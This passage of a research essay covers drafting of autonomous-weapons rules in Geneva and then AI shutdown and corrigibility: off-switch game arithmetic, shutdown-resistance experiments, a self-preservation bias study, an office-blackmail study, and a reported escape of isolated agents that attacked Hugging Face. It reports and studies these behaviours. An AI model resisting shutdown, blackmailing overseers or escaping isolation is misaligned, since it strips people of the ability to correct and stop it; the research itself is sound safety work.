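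Türkiye went further than the United States on this point. It said that the references to control set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument, which is roughly what the ICRC, Austria and Brazil hoped it would become.

The December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch asked the group to put "human" before both nouns. In September, both In den Bosch and Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgment". If this is the adopted wording, "human" is attached only to "judgment", and a lawyer could argue that software may exercise the control as long as a person exercises the judgement. That reading seems strained, since the text was meant to keep people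 in charge, but the drafters could easily have ruled it out by putting "human" before both nouns.

The ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but found two large gaps in it. One was that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk striking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them too.

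The other gap was that the text no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, as earlier drafts had. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon arrives. This possibility is also the best argument for the restriction when nobody can stop the weapon. If the operator can't correct a judgement after launch, the law can at least confine the weapon to targets whose military status won't change.

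In the last week, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on acquiring weapons. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. He explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted this. The removal matters for weapons with fixed missions, because states usually decide when ordering such weapons that nobody will be able to stop them.

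### China and the impossibility of termination

In a working paper of April 2018, China described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics. One was "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started. The others were lethality, the absence of human control throughout the task, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what humans expect. In 2022 China used the same list to define "unacceptable" weapons, which it would prohibit. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as humans could suspend them at any time.

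Taken alone, China's termination criterion is stricter than the Geneva clause, because it requires that people be able to stop the weapon, and a timer is not enough. But most readers take China to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, because it would kill indiscriminately, learn new functions on its own and not respond to its owner's commands. A Harpy with no link can't be stopped, but it strikes only radars and learns nothing, so it would not be prohibited. It would also fail China's test for an acceptable weapon, since nobody can suspend it. China has bought Harpies, and it does not say in its papers what should happen to weapons that are neither unacceptable nor acceptable under its tests.

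The criterion would be more useful as a separate requirement. If China proposed that every autonomous weapon, whatever its other characteristics, must let a human terminate its mission, it would be asking for more than the ICRC did in August. China's statement after the adoption contains no sign of such a proposal. In it, China welcomed the report, supported the continuous development of rules and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

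### The clauses on accountability

The last part of the December draft, on responsibility, begins from the principle that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in *Box V* (2026). States must ensure, in line with their obligations under humanitarian law, that individuals can be held to account, and must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should also provide interfaces that people can understand, clear instructions, and training in what the weapon can and can't do.

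These clauses rule out the excuse that the machine decided. They help less with the more common problem of several people each doing a small part of the job. At Minab, a chain of command existed throughout, but an agency still passed the old label to a headquarters, and no one corrected it.

A change to another paragraph bears on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Under the December draft, states would ensure that users understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. In den Bosch said on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the text would now require only that these things *can* be understood. This fits the tracing condition's requirement that somebody be in a position to understand. But that person must also know that others may rightly hold them to account, and a commander does not meet both requirements just because an engineer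 could follow the weapon's manual.

An inquiry relies largely on records to find out what happened. The July draft required that the weapons function in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in humanitarian law, and In den Bosch kept the paragraph but added explanations of what the words require. If "traceable" means that someone must record which signal a weapon matched and how closely, the requirement would fill the gap in the record left when a Harpy destroys itself, which nothing else in the December draft would do.

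The draft also said that states must have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations. In den Bosch shortened one of the closing paragraphs, apparently this one, to avoid dictating to states or interfering in their internal affairs. The long delay over the Minab findings suggests that relying on internal investigations was a weakness even before that change.

### The decision of November 2026

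The experts sent their report to the convention's Review Conference, recommending that it endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Austria said that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve anything, and asked for negotiations. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Of these, 66 were among the convention's 128 parties, just over half. Under the convention, however, a single objection is enough to prevent a decision.

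Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Activists blamed the United States as well. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but accepted that one could view it less favourably.

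"Elaborate" could mean drafting or more talk. Delegations that want to draft have a text that Russia, China and the United States all accepted in September, and it will be awkward for any of those three states to argue in 2027 that a weapon should be allowed to change its own mission. They will find it much easier to keep defending weapons that nobody can stop, because the "or" in the December wording already gives them an alternative to requiring that a weapon can be stopped.

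States that don't want to wait could negotiate outside the convention, as others did with cluster munitions, though Russia says that would be counterproductive. The cluster munitions treaty took little more than a year to negotiate because no single government could veto it. Its members have been banned from using most cluster munitions since 2010, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

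## Stopping and redirecting more capable AI systems

The Geneva clause on deactivation assumes that a weapon will stop once it receives the order. That is reasonable for a Tomahawk, whose software has no incentive to finish the mission. A missile without a receiver cannot receive the order, but a more capable AI system might receive it, interpret it correctly and carry on. Since at least 2015, researchers have studied why this could happen, and since 2025 they have also tested whether it does, mostly on language models that write software.

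### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 many people came to believe that a weapon had already done this. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain about a drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. According to PolitiFact's account of the talk, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone responded to a "no-go" by attacking its operator. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it attacked the communication tower instead.

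No test in which an AI-powered drone attacked its operators is known to have happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports a spokesperson's statement that the Air Force has run no such simulation. Hamilton admitted he misspoke and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still called it a "plausible outcome".

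The story is therefore an argument, not evidence. If training rewards destroyed missile sites and gives nothing for obedience, an operator who says no is an obstacle to earning reward. The part about the tower is more interesting because the imagined designers had forbidden one way of overcoming that obstacle without removing the incentive to overcome it.

### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of a corrigible system, which accepts correction even though rational agents have reasons by default to resist it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the earlier paper's four conditions for corrigibility. The system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break,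 and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves.

Operators can redirect a Tomahawk in flight while its communications link works. The missile cannot deceive them, and nobody expects it to repair its own receiver. A working link is enough for a missile, but corrigibility requires much more of a system that can affect how people control it.

An AI system has a default reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of death, because staying on helps with almost any task. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, cannot fetch it after someone has switched it off. Thorstad objects that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying on may serve one while damaging another. This is a fair objection to treating resistance as inevitable, and it means that whether a system resists depends on which goals training has produced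 and how the system weighs them.

An obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10. If shutting down is worth 5, the system does better by keeping people away from the shutdown button, while at 15 it does better by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by misbehaving. At exactly 10 the system is indifferent and has neither incentive, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. MIRI, where three of the corrigibility paper's four authors worked, acknowledges in its announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2014), that no proposal had yet met all the aims, and calls the problem "wide-open".

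The philosopher Elliott Thornley later stated a narrower version of the problem, which is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will reliably try to keep the button unpressed if it expects a better result that way, and will try to get the button pressed if it expects a better result from shutdown.

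One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption, and gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Likewise, a system might prefer to finish its task unless somebody has told it to stop. The theorem doesn't rule out such a system, but the example doesn't show how to train one.

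A designer could also rank obeying a stop command above every other objective, instead of giving it a large value on the same scale. In *The Law of Stop*, the lawyer Perez (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can rule out disobedience in every case, because a large enough reward for the task would outweigh the penalty.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give a system a reason to let a human decide whether it acts. Their robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once on a plan whose value to the human is *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

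A human who judges well will allow the plan if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative. Waiting for the human therefore yields the larger of *U* and 0, for an average of E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the cases the robot considers possible. A robot that decides alone must make one choice for all those cases, so the best average it can achieve is max(E[*U*], 0). This is never more than the average from waiting, because the human can choose differently in each case.

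Suppose a software agent is about to delete some old files. Deleting them is worth +10 if nobody needs them, which has probability 0.7, and −20 if somebody does, which has probability 0.3.

- Deleting without asking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Asking the owner first: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The difference of 6 is the average loss that the owner prevents.

The agent needs a connection to ask. If the connection fails with probability *q* and the agent then leaves the files alone, asking is worth 7(1 − *q*). This is better than deleting without asking if *q* is below 6/7, or about 86 percent, so even a very poor connection is worth using. If the agent instead deletes the files when it gets no answer, asking is worth 7(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 7 − 6*q*.

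| Chance that the connection fails | Ask, and leave the files if there is no answer | Ask, and delete if there is no answer | Delete without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 25% | 5.25 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 86% (6/7) | 1 | 1.86 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting is the better default here only because a blind deletion has a slightly positive value on average. If the chance that somebody needs the files rose above one third, that value would turn negative and the agent should leave the files alone. Choosing what a drone does when it loses its link involves the same comparison, but is complicated by the possibility that an enemy caused the loss. The average also doesn't show who is harmed, and 3 in 10 blind deletions destroy something that somebody needed.

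### When the human errs or the system is sure

If the owner answers wrongly with the same probability *e* whether or not the files matter, asking is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 7 − 13*e*. That is still better than deleting without asking unless the owner is wrong more than 46 percent of the time, so an agent this uncertain should consult even a careless supervisor.

The result changes if the agent is 99 percent sure that nobody needs the files. Deleting them at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so asking is better only if the owner errs less than about 2 percent of the time. If the agent is completely certain, any chance of human error makes asking the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences will defer only to a human who never errs.

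In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. The car's confidence is justified here, but a system equally confident in a wrong goal is dangerous because it will treat a correct order to stop as a human mistake.

For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

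Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the plan proceed, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the plan gets better. P(*C*) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend on how good the plan is. If the human presses the switch at random, π′ is zero and only the loss from being overruled is left. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the human sometimes errs, the robot will leave its switch alone only when it is uncertain, although uncertainty may not be enough.

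Designers cannot solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible, because a system that has to ask about everything is safe but not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it less certain than that loses more value as the number of possible actions grows.

A system's uncertainty about its goal, which gives it a reason to defer to people, can also run out. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection, which came from MIRI, with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour but not about the paperclips, so it has a reason to let people correct it about the colour but none to let them stop the project. Once it has learned everything it thinks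 people can teach it, it has no reason to defer to them at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede the related point that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

The objection seems right, and it narrows the conclusion the game supports. The system defers only while it has doubts about whatever it has actually got wrong. The game also assumes that the robot aims at the human's good, which is the part developers find hardest to guarantee.

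### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, ran the best-known tests of whether models accept shutdown. In its 2025 experiments, a model requested and solved maths problems one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted it as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

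According to Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally*, OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs in the first round when it was instructed to allow one, and in 79 without that instruction. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models tested always complied with the instruction. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered 9 times and Claude Sonnet 3.7 interfered 3 times.

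A later round covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs without an instruction to comply. Adding one reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2 percent of runs. Perez adds that most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank a user's message. This is awkward for developers, who would naturally put such a rule there.

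Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. The researchers built a similar test and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting. The user had told the model to finish the problems, and a shutdown would prevent that. The model was often unsure which instruction took priority, and sometimes suggested that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle. The researchers then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

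| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Finish the problems first, and shut down afterwards | 100% |

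o3 and o4-mini also complied with the clear instructions in every run, with 500 runs each. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the 7 percent in the first row does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93 percent of runs.

The threat of replacement should have brought out any strong drive to survive in the models, but it did not. The researchers conclude that the test reveals a risk of accidents from unclear orders, but little about models pursuing their own aims. They do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs in their setup.

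A commenter on the post replied that the models had still reasoned as the theory predicts, treating shutdown as an obstacle to the task and allowing it only because they currently give explicit instructions more weight. Developers can write such an instruction for each behaviour they foresee, but probably not for others. One of the researchers answered that reasoning about a single assigned task differs from a general tendency to stay on.

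This distinction matters less to someone trying to stop a system than it does in theory, because a model that keeps running to finish its task still hasn't stopped. It matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, because better instructions can deal with confusion about priorities but may only hide a general tendency to keep running.

Thorstad also objects to reading too much into Palisade's results, because they come from a single harmless task and because one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after models were instructed to comply. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But they offer little reassurance to a developer who leaves out the instruction, since without it three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time.

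### A button on the wall, and threats in an office

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog that was patrolling a room with a large red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to keep the robot running in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the physical robot could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation.

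The button looked like a physical switch, but it only told software to shut the robot dog down, and the model had access to that software. A button that disconnected the battery from the motors would have stopped the dog whatever the model did. This is easy to arrange for a robot in a room but much harder for an aircraft, which could fall on somebody if its motors lost power.

The highest rates of resistance come from deliberately stressful scenarios. Perez describes an Anthropic study in which models in a simulated company faced decommissioning. Leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 percent of runs. In a benchmark of realistic scenarios without such pressure, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. Perez considers gradual drift the more common failure in realistic settings. In this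 kind of failure, an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it crosses a line. In one study, a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, on average between three and four steps in advance, which is enough notice to make a stop much more useful.

### Asking a system about its own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour keeping themselves in service when nobody orders a shutdown. The study gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about software upgrades, each comparing a deployed system with a slightly better candidate. Each model judged every case twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the candidate, with identical figures. The study counts how often a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in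 the second.

Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a fast version of Grok 4. Biased models often raised switching costs when they were the deployed model but dismissed those costs when they were the candidate, especially if the candidate was less than two points better. More reasoning before the answer usually lowered the rate. In one pair of Qwen models, the version trained to reason at length had a rate of 33 percent, compared with 77 percent for the other.

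This may come from playing an assigned role more than from a tendency to stay in service, since a model that has just read that it is the candidate may argue the candidate's case. No model in the study interfered with anything. Under either reading, a company should not let a system help decide whether to replace it.

### Stop orders with a signature

In the maths test, the model might reasonably have doubted whether the shutdown notice was real. The newest experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), addresses that doubt directly. The researchers took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a stop request and recorded the next response. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature showing that the request came from its authorised operator.

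The recordings came from two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The tests covered seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten interruption points per task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

With the signature check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3 percent of tests on each benchmark. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature protocol. In a further set, they hid a forged stop request, which the agent was supposed to ignore, in files and query results that it read during its work. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

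| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check available | Obeyed a forged stop, no check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

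Without a check, the models that stopped most reliably for their operators were also the most likely to stop for a forger. Signatures probably don't account for all of the improvement in the first column, because the protocol also clarified the instructions, much as Google DeepMind had, by naming a trusted operator and listing the possible responses.

But unclear authority cannot explain every failure. Among the SWE-chat responses that did not comply, 61 percent came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. Such cases were rare, roughly 180 out of 21,000. Some of these agents said they wanted to finish the work first. Others treated a stop as a deadline, as when Kimi K3 responded to a message about its budget with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

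In most failures on the programming benchmarks, too, the agent proposed its next command as if nothing had happened, without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss these failures.

The experiment's limitations all tend to make its results look too optimistic. It measured only how agents responded to a stop request, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would have scored perfectly. The agents' goals came from the user's task, so the results do not cover an agent with a harmful goal left over from training. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged the benchmark recordings very likely to be tests, but rated the SWE-chat sessions about as likely to be tests as real use, so the SWE-chat figures are the most informative of the three.

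### Stopping a system without its cooperation

Perez distinguishes between a language model, which only produces text, and the ordinary program that acts on that text, a distinction these experiments tend to blur. The model can write a request to send an email or delete a file, but the program has to carry it out, and the program holds the passwords and the network connection. An operator can therefore stop an agent by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. This works as long as the agent cannot reach the controls and the operator knows where it is running.

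Neither condition held in July 2026. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face had no authority over the agents and no way to communicate with them, so it could only defend its own computers.

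Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. Strategic Air Command feared similar misuse of stolen stop codes, but this stranger did not need a code.

### Fixed goals and correctable ones

Fixing an AI system's goal before it starts work keeps the goal from drifting as the system learns and prevents an impostor from replacing it. But it also preserves any mistakes the designers made in the goal. The missile that hit the school in Minab followed a mistaken label for two hours at most, while an AI system that runs for months can repeat a mistake every day.

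A missile with the wrong target does nothing to protect its mission file, but a more capable AI system with a fixed goal may have a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since the change would make the system less likely to achieve it. Such a system would also be better able to stop them. Fixed goals therefore suit simple systems on short tasks, where designers can check the goal thoroughly and the damage from an error ends soon.

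A correctable system avoids being stuck with a bad goal, but its safety depends on how reliably it complies and on who can send the correction. Suppose that in a year a company has good reason to stop 30 agents, and forgers try to stop another 20. At Gemini's rates without a signature check, the company would stop about 29 of its 30, and forgers would stop about 16 of their 20. At Qwen's rates, the company would stop only 16, but forgers would stop none. Gemini's pattern is clearly better if a needless stop wastes an afternoon's work and a failed one destroys a customer's database. Qwen's might be better for a gun defending a ship against missiles, since a needless stop could let a missile sink the ship.

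A signature check makes this choice less difficult. It also suggests that designers should keep the goal correctable, but put the rules about who may correct it, and the limits on what the system can reach, in software that the model cannot alter. Similarly, Golden Horde's bombs could change their targets but not the rules for changing them.

More people should be able to stop a capable system than to give it a new goal, because a forged stop command usually wastes time, whereas a forged redirection puts the system to work for somebody else. This applies only when stopping is safe. An agent halfway through moving a company's records may do more damage by halting at once than by finishing.

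The law specifies little about who these people should be. The European Union's AI Act requires that an overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez notes that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, most cases of fraud and deepfakes lacked somebody with the authority to order one, while most cases involving vehicles, robots and agents lacked the technical means.

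Even a government order can affect far more people than it targets. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the network defenders for whom it had built Mythos 5. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order.
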